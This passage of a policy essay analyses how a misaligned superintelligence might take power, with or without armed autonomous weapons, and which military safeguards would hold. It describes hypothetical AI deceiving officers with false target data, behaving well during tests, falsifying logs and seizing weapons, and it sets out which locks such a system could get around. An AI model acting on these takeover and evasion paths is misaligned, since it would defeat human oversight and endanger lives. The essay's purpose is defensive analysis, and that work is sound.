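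The RAND team did not examine armed machines as a separate threat, but such machines could play a part in that final stage by searching for communities that had isolated themselves from a pandemic. If the pandemic left 800,000 survivors, the machines would have to kill 99.5 percent of them to leave only 4,000. These survivors would be the hardest people to reach and would be spread across every continent, and the mines, refineries and ports that kept the machines running would already have lost nearly all their workers.

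Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, calls a system that could do this "self-sufficient AI". In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes it as AI systems integrated with factories, mines, chip plants and the robots to operate them, so that they can maintain themselves and keep growing in number without human labour. They would keep running even if a plague killed everyone.

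A system short of that point would destroy itself by killing everyone. If 5 percent of its servers failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after 13 years. But they would lose power much sooner, because most power stations need regular deliveries of fuel and all of them need repairs that armed drones can't make.

Large attacks short of extinction could similarly harm the system that launched them. In one scenario from Vermeer and colleagues, hijacked robots attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, endangering a million people and disrupting a third of American container shipping. A system that still depended on imported chips would damage its own supply. Vermeer and colleagues add that skilled workers might be scarce during the repairs if robots had already taken over much of that work.

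A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND report, argues that loss of control would make extinction much easier to bring about later. Whoever controls a population can order some of its members to kill others or to build the weapons, and a system with secure control would not need to hurry. It could keep people working until robots had replaced them, then decide whether to let them live.

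That order of events makes the years before the system becomes self-sufficient especially important. Workers could still shut it down by refusing to supply it, if enough of them understood what it was and acted together. Armed machines could prevent this by guarding power stations and punishing strikes, even if there were far too few of them to hunt down all of humanity.

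## Whether a superintelligence would need armed machines at all

A misaligned superintelligence might be able to stop people from switching it off without using armed machines. It could persuade them to leave it running, make itself too useful to lose, or cause a pandemic. If any of these would work, keeping armed machines out of its reach would not prevent a takeover.

### Taking power without weapons

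When Bogosian opposed a campaign against autonomous weapons in 2017, he argued that a very advanced AI would have many other tools for capturing the world's resources. These included social manipulation, hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, robots of its own and things beyond present human knowledge. He granted that an unfriendly advanced AI might take charge of autonomous weapons, but he thought human precautions would probably not limit such a system. He added that AI safety researchers rarely propose making the world less vulnerable to a superintelligence, because they assume nobody could stop one once it was on the internet.

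For the nearer future, Bogosian argued that autonomous weapons are no easier to hijack than many systems people already rely on. Fighter jets and power plants also run on electronics, and anyone who changed the target coordinates in an ordinary GPS-guided bomb could kill many civilians. He wrote that this rarely happens because military equipment is well protected and hard to access. The comparison is fair about the difficulty of breaking in, but it leaves out that an autonomous fleet can mostly operate without the crew an ordinary bomb needs.

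The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* reaches a similar view of superintelligence, although the institute campaigns against autonomous weapons. It says that a misaligned superintelligence "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection", through which it might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. Even if robots were physically impossible, it could get rich and then pay people to work for it or trick them into doing so. The institute points out that humans control tigers because they are smarter, not because they are stronger. That is true of humanity as a whole, but people control tigers with fences and guns, which took a long time to invent, and intelligence alone would not keep an unarmed person safe in a tiger's cage.

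The best-known routes to a takeover without weapons involve disease. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) outlines a scenario of Bostrom's in which a superintelligence designs a deadly microbe, then recruits or deceives people into obtaining the supplies and making it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares tell a related story in which an AI system copies itself beyond its developer's control, finds money and helpers online, and causes a pandemic. The survivors then depend on AI for treatments and to replace lost workers. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which route a real system would take, but they are more confident that people would lose, much as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess program without foreseeing its moves.

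These scenarios don't require armed drones, but they do require people to carry out an important step. The RAND team's doubts that a pandemic could cause extinction also apply to any plan that relies on disease alone.

### What a mind without a body can do

Yampolskiy argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that a program without a body could still do a lot of harm, which some sceptics doubt, because the world is so connected. With internet access, it could hire people, spend digital money and control connected devices. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise treat a robot body as only one channel of influence, alongside software, organisations and human operators. They cite experiments in which language models learned to use outside software, but caution that success in a test does not show a model could reliably run critical infrastructure.

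The incidents of July 2026 went beyond such tests, because AI agents broke into a real company's servers and tried to trick strangers into accepting malicious code. Software can therefore act on the world without a body, though the sceptics still have a point about how much it can do and how fast.

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, compares an isolated AI to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can barely move or speak. He argues that an AI that can neither communicate nor move anything cannot affect anyone, however intelligent it is. He counts words as a means of action, noting that Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense* helped start the American Revolution. But he denies that intelligence always wins, since snakes have tiny brains yet bite about 5 million people a year and kill 100,000 of them.

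Sotos's most useful point is that even a superintelligence might need time to carry out a plan. A machine might become superintelligent in minutes and immediately think of an unbeatable plan, but the plan might require something that does not yet exist, such as radio transmitters every thousand feet across the world, which no amount of intelligence could produce at once. He calls the delay a "vulnerability window", during which people could still stop the plan. He uses it to argue against the view that defence is hopeless because a superintelligence would foresee and evade every attempt.

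Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system's practical power depends on its resources, the authority people have given it and its ability to coordinate with others, as well as its intelligence. A moderately intelligent system that many institutions rely on could have more influence than a far more intelligent one that isn't connected to anything.

### An early AI that uses what already exists

Armed machines could shorten Sotos's window, because a system that gained control of existing weapons would not have to wait for new ones. This is the strength of Turchin's scenario of a "young AI" with no time to develop new technology. He thinks even Skynet's decision in the Terminator films to seize existing weapons and attack at once is more or less rational.

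A misaligned system might be short of time because its developer was about to replace it or had started to suspect it, or because a rival system was catching up. It would then have to act with the abilities it had, and existing weapons could make up for what it could not yet invent. Khursheed and Turner reach a similar conclusion from the way militaries are bringing AI into command.

Turchin goes further. He thinks a catastrophe with drones might come before superintelligence, and even prevent anyone from building it, because a standing army of robots lowers the intelligence needed to cause one. But he also admits that military robots may matter little if other weapons of mass destruction outperform them. Biological weapons, for example, may be much cheaper, though harder to control, and an AI that could make one in time would have less use for drones.

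### A model with two thresholds

A simple model, which none of these writers uses, shows where Bogosian and Turchin disagree. Let H be the lowest capability at which a misaligned system could take over without armed machines, and L the lowest at which it could do so with them. L cannot be higher than H, because a system with armed machines need not use them.

Suppose a conflict comes when the system's capability is c. If c is below L, the system fails even with weapons. If c is at least H, it succeeds even without them. Weapons change the outcome only if c is at least L but below H, so the risk they add is:

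probability of a conflict × probability that L ≤ c < H when it comes

The table assumes a 10 percent chance of a conflict and varies how capable the system is likely to be when the conflict happens. All the probabilities are made up for illustration.

| When the conflict comes | Chance that c is below L | Chance that c is between L and H | Chance that c is H or higher | Takeover risk without weapons | Takeover risk with weapons |
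|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| In between | 50% | 20% | 30% | 3% | 5% |
| Late | 15% | 5% | 80% | 8% | 8.5% |

If the conflict comes early, Turchin is right, because weapons quadruple the risk of a takeover. If it comes late, Bogosian is nearly right, because weapons add only half a percentage point to a risk of 8 percent. The total risk is also highest in the late case, so someone who thinks weapons hardly matter may worry more about AI than someone who thinks they matter a great deal.

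Much depends on how long AI systems would spend between L and H. Suppose the chance of a conflict is 10 percent a year during that period. The total chance of a conflict would be 19 percent if the period lasted two years and 0.4 percent if it lasted two weeks. People who expect AI to improve itself very suddenly therefore have good reason to side with Bogosian, while those who expect gradual improvement have more reason to side with Turchin.

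A system might also choose when to start the conflict. Without weapons, a system between L and H could cooperate until it passed H and then take over. Suppose people have an even chance of discovering and correcting it before then. Half of the takeovers that weapons made possible would then have happened later without them, so weapons would add 1 percentage point in the middle row instead of 2. In such cases, the absence of weapons gives people more time, which helps only if they use it to find the problem.

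Both thresholds could change. If advances in biotechnology made a deadly pandemic much easier to cause, H would fall, perhaps as far as L, at which point armed machines would no longer make a difference. Better protection of laboratories would raise H, which would lower the total risk but increase the share that armed machines account for. L would fall if militaries gave AI systems more authority over weapons. It might rise if people had armed machines that the system could not take over, since people could use these against the stolen ones. Those secure machines might raise H too.

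The model's biggest simplification is treating capability as a single number. A system might be excellent at biology and poor at deceiving officers, or the reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a system's effective power as a function of its cognitive abilities, autonomy, resources, authority and coordination, and of the institutions around it, but don't claim to know what that function is. Nobody has measured L or H, so the model can show what the disagreement depends on but not who is right.

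### Dangerous tools before superintelligence

Sotos would object that this puts too much emphasis on the AI. He distinguishes a central system, which does the thinking, from the peripheral systems through which it acts on the world, such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology or an army. He thinks the danger lies in the peripheral systems. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but he could kill a million people in two years through the Soviet security apparatus. Sotos writes that Stalin could not have done so in Switzerland with the same brain.

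He concludes that people should deal with the peripheral systems first. A malicious person with good specialised software could do almost anything a superintelligence could do with an existing tool, and could do it sooner. In Bostrom's microbe scenario, for example, people could supply both the malice and the laboratory work, so the danger could arise before a superintelligence exists. Limiting the tool would help against both malicious people and a superintelligence.

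Sotos supports this with a calculation. Suppose N people can each end civilisation, and each has an independent probability P of doing so in any year. The median time until one of them does is:

ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P))

If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, it has a median of 231 years left. Adding a superintelligence that is no more likely than one of them to end it shortens the median by at most about 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

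The weak point is the assumption that the superintelligence is no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a system with a 5 percent chance each year of ending civilisation, which he calculates is equivalent to about 50,000 of his biologists. Adding that to the original 3,000 cuts the median from 231 years to about 13, so such a system would matter. He argues that the world will have 50,000 people able to cause such a disaster before it has software that would try to kill everyone. As a rough estimate of how many people have the right skills, he counts about 180,000 who wrote at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median would be 3.8 years. But writing papers on genetics does not show that someone could end civilisation, and the one-in-a-million chance is also an assumption.

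Sotos also describes a ceiling effect. If people already had a 99 percent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most 1 percentage point to the risk. The same limit applies to a superintelligence's weapons, since they can add little to the chance of a takeover if it is almost certain without them.

He includes killer robots among the tools that people could build without a superintelligence, but he ranks biotechnology much higher because far more people might be able to misuse it. Drones also fit poorly into his calculation, which counts people who could end civilisation, because a person with a drone fleet probably could not. A superintelligence, however, might use the same fleet to protect itself while it did something worse.

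### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that the attention to physical weapons is misplaced for a different reason. They compare a rogue drone or robot tank to an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of fuel, ammunition or spare parts. Armies can also fit physical weapons with controls that let people override them. Dubber and Lazar worry more about AI agents that plan and carry out military cyberattacks by themselves.

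Software has no such supply problem. If an agent spread across many networks, defenders might never know whether they had found every copy. Dubber and Lazar expect governments to build such agents anyway, because threatening a rival's electricity, fuel and water is a cheap way to coerce it. A small state might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its government.

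They point out that much simpler programs have already done great damage. The computer worms WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in losses, though neither could adapt to what it found. To the objection that a large AI model would be too conspicuous to spread, they reply that hackers have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of major companies without being detected quickly.

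When Dubber and Lazar wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent. They considered agents weakest at the final stage of an attack, when the agent decides what to do with its access. The Hugging Face attack has since shown that agents can organise a large intrusion without instructions. Dubber and Lazar also accept that a model split across distant computers would run slowly, but they expect engineers to overcome this limit.

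The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets one drone against an agent with many copies. A large fleet with its own depots would last much longer than a single drone. Overrides also don't help with weapons that fly without a radio link. Software depends on electricity, so an agent that brought down a region's power grid would soon lose its copies there.

Dubber and Lazar's claim is also about catastrophe rather than extinction. The definition of catastrophe they use includes disasters on the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, and they expect manual controls and paper records to help people recover. A long failure of water and electricity could kill a great many people but would not by itself give an AI permanent control over the survivors.

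A misaligned superintelligence's cyber agents could disrupt a country and hide from its government, but unlike armed machines, they could not physically guard a power station. In the model, better cyber agents would lower H by making it easier to take over without armed machines. If Dubber and Lazar are right about how dangerous these agents could become, physical weapons may matter less to a takeover than they do now.

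### Whether one worry distracts from the other

People have accused both sides of this debate of distracting from the real danger. Turchin reports that some people in the AI safety community dismiss autonomous weapons as a distraction from superintelligence, and cites Bogosian's post. Sotos says that worrying about superintelligence draws attention away from dangerous tools that already exist. A broader version of Sotos's argument, common in the press, is that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI does today.

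*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this broader charge as a formal argument. According to this argument, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to future AI.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk caused the rise in investment, though this does not rule it out. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it both attracted investors and alarmed people. Even if such talk did increase investment, the extra money could pay for work on both present and future harms. Uuk, one of the colleagues, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned about existential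 risk, so he has a stake in the answer.

In their survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reject the idea that people have to choose between working on safe AI and working on problems that sceptics consider more urgent. They write of a "false appearance of scarcity" and argue that work on safe AI could help with many of those problems. That may be true of research, but attention is scarce in some places. In diplomacy, for example, time spent negotiating over drones leaves less for negotiating over AI training.

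For someone worried about superintelligence, whether that year would be wasted depends on the gap between L and H. If a conflict is likely to come while AI systems are in the gap, limits on armed machines also protect against a takeover. If systems will pass through the gap in weeks, the case for such limits rests almost entirely on what people might do with the weapons.

Bogosian proposed that people worried about AI should help to develop and test autonomous weapons instead of campaigning for a ban. He thought that these weapons would face the strictest demands for safety, reliability and ethics anywhere, and that the lessons could then spread to civilian AI. His proposal depends on armies making those demands, but in 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office.

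## Which safeguards would keep weapons out of a misaligned system's control

Armies can put safeguards on the weapon, on the link that carries its orders, in the command post, and outside the chain of command. Each blocks some of the ways a misaligned AI system could gain weapons but leaves others open. For example, a lock that keeps out an intruder won't stop a system that has deceived the officer with the key.

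### On the weapon

A safeguard on a weapon is strongest when the weapon's main software cannot change it. If a time limit exists only in the mission file, whoever rewrites the file can remove it, but a separate timer that cuts power to the warhead would keep running.

If a crew had to reset that timer by hand after every hour of use, a system that hijacked the fleet would control it for an hour at most. It could still carry out one attack, but it could not use the drones to hold a mine or a power station. The limit is a poor fit for sentry guns and naval drones, which armies want to work for weeks without a visit. Sentry guns are also among the machines that would be best at guarding a data centre.

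Confining drones to a fixed area would stop an intruder from sending a fleet to attack the fleet's own base or a city behind the front. An attacker could try to get around this limit by broadcasting false satellite navigation signals, though this is harder if the drones navigate by camera, as long-range Ukrainian drones already do. But the limit gives no protection if the system that writes the mission also sets the boundary.

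The United States has long fitted many of its nuclear warheads with electronic locks, so that a crew cannot arm them without a code from higher command. A cheap chip could do a similar job in a drone. It would block a thief or a hacker, but not a crew that believed a false order and entered the code. The planning software must also not have access to the codes, but a commander who wants to launch 500 drones at once will be tempted to let the software enter them.

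The simplest safeguard is a plug that a soldier can pull out to break the weapon's firing circuit. No software can put the plug back. This protects weapons in a depot, but nobody can remove the plug from a drone in flight or from a sentry robot that shoots whoever approaches it.

### On the link

A separate network keeps out an intruder working over the internet, but not a planning assistant that the military has installed on that network.

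Authentication guards against forged orders by using a digital signature, which lets a drone check that an order came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. The signature cannot show whether the order is lawful or based on accurate information. If the planning software holds the key, its false orders will carry valid signatures, so the key should be kept in a device that a person operates.

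An attacker could also compromise a weapon before it reaches the army. The first American policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012, listed enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of industry among the causes of failure, according to FAS. Now an AI model that writes a weapon's code could also build in a hidden loyalty. Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 treat AI-written code as unverified and require a person to approve any AI-written change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers also have to record which models they used, so investigators could look up what a model had written if it later proved to be misaligned. Human review helps much less with a flaw inside a neural network.

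Finally, no single system should be able to command every fleet, so that an army still has weapons to use against any that an intruder steals. But the Pentagon wants its planned headquarters for uncrewed forces to bring scattered drone efforts under one four-star commander by 1 October 2027, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). That headquarters could still use several independent systems, and the danger would come from letting one program send orders to all the drones. The September software rules also tell developers to reuse existing code where they can, which saves money but could put the same flaw in many weapons.

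### In the command post

Requiring a person to authorise each attack prevents a system that can plan attacks but cannot launch them from attacking on its own. The system could still deceive that person into approving an attack, and the risk depends on what the person can see. If the planning software supplies both the target and the information used to check it, the officer isn't really checking the target. The officer also needs enough time and must be able to refuse without ruining their career.

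A related rule would deny any general-purpose model the authority to fire. The model could draft a mission, but the weapons would accept the order only from a person's device. A misaligned model could not use the weapons by itself, though it could still influence what people ordered.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) try to close this gap in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They consider labels such as "human in the loop" too vague, and propose stricter oversight for any military system that meets two conditions. The system must need machine learning to function, in a way that creates risks specific to AI, and it must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if, like a planning assistant, it only gives advice.

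### Whether human control becomes nominal at speed

A large military can supply enough people to check its target lists properly, though many critics doubt that a person can control a process that produces hundreds of targets a day. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the 1,000 targets of the first day of the Iran war would have needed about 333 hours of checking, or 28 people on 12-hour shifts. If officers approve a list of buildings in a hurry, the cause is mostly a decision about staffing and deadlines.

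Extra staff do not help when each decision must be made quickly. A mobile missile launcher may leave within 20 minutes, and a drone fighting another drone has only seconds to act. People can control such a fight only beforehand, by limiting where the weapons may go, what they may attack and for how long. If those limits are the only control, an intruder must not be able to rewrite them.

The Pentagon's new targeting principles allow for this to become normal. They say that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV published. They also acknowledge serious moral and legal dilemmas and call for clear ethical guidelines, but do not supply any. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command,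 can imagine AI choosing the targets if people are confident that it will be violent only where they intend.

An army could test its approval process by planting false targets in exercises. Approval would be a real barrier if reviewers rejected 45 out of 50, but little more than a formality if they rejected five. Even a high rejection rate would be an upper limit on how well reviewers would do against a superintelligence, which could probably invent more convincing false targets than the testers did.

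### Outside the chain of command

Independent testers can find flaws that a weapon's developers missed or preferred not to report. In an example from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, designers train a weapon for many climates but test it only in temperate Europe, and it then performs badly in the tropics. Testing is a weaker safeguard against a misaligned system that can recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

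Rushed approval weakens this safeguard further. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days, and the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The order is understandable when drones are attacking troops, but without a repeat review, no second team will look for problems the first one missed.

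Reporting matters because an incident in one unit may be the only warning another unit gets. The public knows little about how the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process. Inspectors outside the chain of command could examine incidents that remain classified if they had security clearances and access to the logs. They would also need to keep their own logs in case an AI system falsified the others, since METR found falsified records in some transcripts from OpenAI's agents.

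### One false order, step by step

Suppose an army commands 500 drones by voice through a language model. An officer orders an attack on military vehicles at a river crossing. The model is misaligned and instead writes a mission to attack the army's own fuel depot, 60 kilometres behind the front.

1. The officer reviews the mission. If the screen shows the model's own summary, she sees a river crossing and approves. If separate software plots the coordinates straight from the mission file, she sees the depot and refuses.
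2. If she approves, her hardware key signs the file. The drones will reject the order if the model changes the coordinates afterwards. If it had changed them beforehand, the signature is valid.
3. The launch crew has set a permitted area from its own map, which leaves out the depot. The drones will not arm there, whatever the officer has signed.
4. If the crew copied the area from the model's file, the drones attack. The timer disarms them within the hour, by which time the depot may be on fire.

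The officer's review or the limit on where the weapon can operate would probably stop the order, as long as either one used information that the model did not supply.

A less obvious lie would be much harder to stop. If the model kept the river crossing as the target but labeled a column of refugees in trucks as a military convoy, the place, time and signature would all be correct. Only someone with another source of information, such as a reconnaissance team, could catch the error. The technical locks are therefore good at keeping weapons away from targets that are never legitimate, including the army's own bases, but poor at correcting a false account of the battlefield.

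How people respond to a refused order also matters. Suppose three independent checks each catch 90 percent of false orders, so that one in 1,000 gets through. If the army removes the model that sent the order after the first refusal, the model has about a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding. If people treat each refusal as a glitch and leave the model in place, it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

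### American rules in December 2026

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), whose current version took effect in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. When the Pentagon released it, the official Michael Horowitz told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that it set requirements and did not prohibit any particular weapon. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), people who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

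The directive covers weapons, but a misaligned system is more likely to gain influence through the software that plans their use. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring planning software under the same reviews as weapons.

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a new review every year. The memorandum calls for AI that is controllable, steerable and safe from unauthorised interference (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*), but also for faster adoption. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to warn of the risks of a rapid revision and ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' use of their judgement (Gallego, 2026).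 The deadline passed in early September, but there is no clear public evidence that the Pentagon has issued a revision, so the 2023 version still seems to apply.

A defence secretary can change a directive without asking Congress, so some lawmakers want firmer rules. The 2026 defence act includes a section on notifying Congress when the Pentagon waives the directive's review (U.S. Congress, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the 2027 bill to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, Senate Democrats blocked that bill in July in protest at the Iran war, and the Senate had not advanced it by the autumn.

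### The Geneva talks

UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons show how many governments want international rules, but they are not binding. The Assembly has passed one every year since 2023. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a call for negotiations, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

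The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can produce binding rules, and its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). But its 128 members decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol.

Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November, its expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal form. The group's 2023 report gives an idea of the limits involved, listing restrictions on the types of target and on an operation's duration, area and scale, as well as self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. These resemble the timer and the fixed area, but the experts were concerned with the law of war and the protection of civilians. A time limit in ordinary software might satisfy the experts and still be easy for an intruder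 to remove.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal treaty negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, according to diplomats cited by the Greek site InfoCom.

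The talks ended on 21 November, and the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a treaty was still possible and called the outcome a significant achievement, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

In a 2022 working paper, China accepted a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them narrowly. The defining features include that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it teaches itself to do more than people expected. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that such definitions exclude most systems that armies have or will soon get. The ban would not cover a fleet with a working off switch, even if a misaligned system could easily misuse it.

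Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no government would have a veto. States negotiated a landmine treaty this way in the 1990s, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

### Practice for governing advanced AI

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre argues that negotiating over autonomous weapons would be good practice for governing much more capable AI. Both problems involve racing governments, military secrecy and machines that people may fail to predict or control. Existing AI governance bodies tend to leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they gain no experience with the disputes that would matter most in a race for advanced AI. He considered autonomous weapons the easiest place to start because most AI researchers opposed an arms race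 in them, the public disliked them and no strong interest group was pushing for them.

Bogosian was sceptical that arms control would work. He described the research on it as mixed at best, and thought arms control succeeded only while the weapons were not vital to national security. He also doubted that restricting one or two military uses of AI would slow a race much, because AI would strengthen a country's economy as well.

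The record of other weapons gives Bogosian partial support. The convention banned blinding lasers, which no army depended on. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. But agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union helped cut the world's stock of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, even though nuclear weapons were vital to both countries. Ukraine, whose defence depends on drones, was among the countries that supported or could accept a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua. Ukraine's own rules already require a person to make the final decision to strike, so such a protocol might restrict it little.

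Aguirre's view that autonomous weapons are the easiest case is less plausible now that several governments and a growing industry want them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, American military leaders have said that the United States may have to develop them if its competitors do.

A drone treaty would also be hard to verify, which limits how much the practice would teach. Inspectors could count nuclear missiles, but a drone that waits for a pilot's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can remove the need for approval overnight. Large data centres are much easier to find and count, so an agreement to limit the training of advanced AI might be easier to check. The diplomatic experience would carry over, though so far it has mostly taught governments that a few objections can stop a treaty.

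### What a treaty could do against a superintelligence

A treaty against building autonomous weapons would leave fewer of them for a misaligned superintelligence to seize, because it would bind the governments that build them, even if the superintelligence itself ignored it.

A partial treaty would do more to stop a misaligned system from ruling a whole population by force than to stop it from defending its own servers. Suppose a treaty cut the number of ground robots that can attack without an operator from a million to 50,000. Guarding the 100-kilometre power line in the earlier example took about 300 machines, so the system would still have enough for more than 160 such lines. It would have far too few to replace 500,000 human enforcers in a country of 50 million people.

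A treaty's effect also depends on which targets it covers. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross both want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would cover robots that shoot intruders, one of the most useful kinds for guarding a data centre. It would still allow weapons that shoot down missiles, which a misaligned system would need against a national military.

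A treaty on autonomous weapons might only require a pilot to approve attacks, which would leave millions of armed drones for a misaligned superintelligence to take over. The superintelligence could itself write the software for the drones to target without a pilot. To keep the drones out of its control, the treaty would have to either require locks that software cannot remove or limit the number of drones. Ukraine and Russia are very unlikely to accept limits on numbers during their war.

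A treaty could also make it harder for a misaligned system to have new weapons built. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems persuade their governments to build robot armies by telling each that the other is ahead. If both governments had agreed to inspections, they could check that claim, and they would have reason to question a system that urged them to break the agreement.
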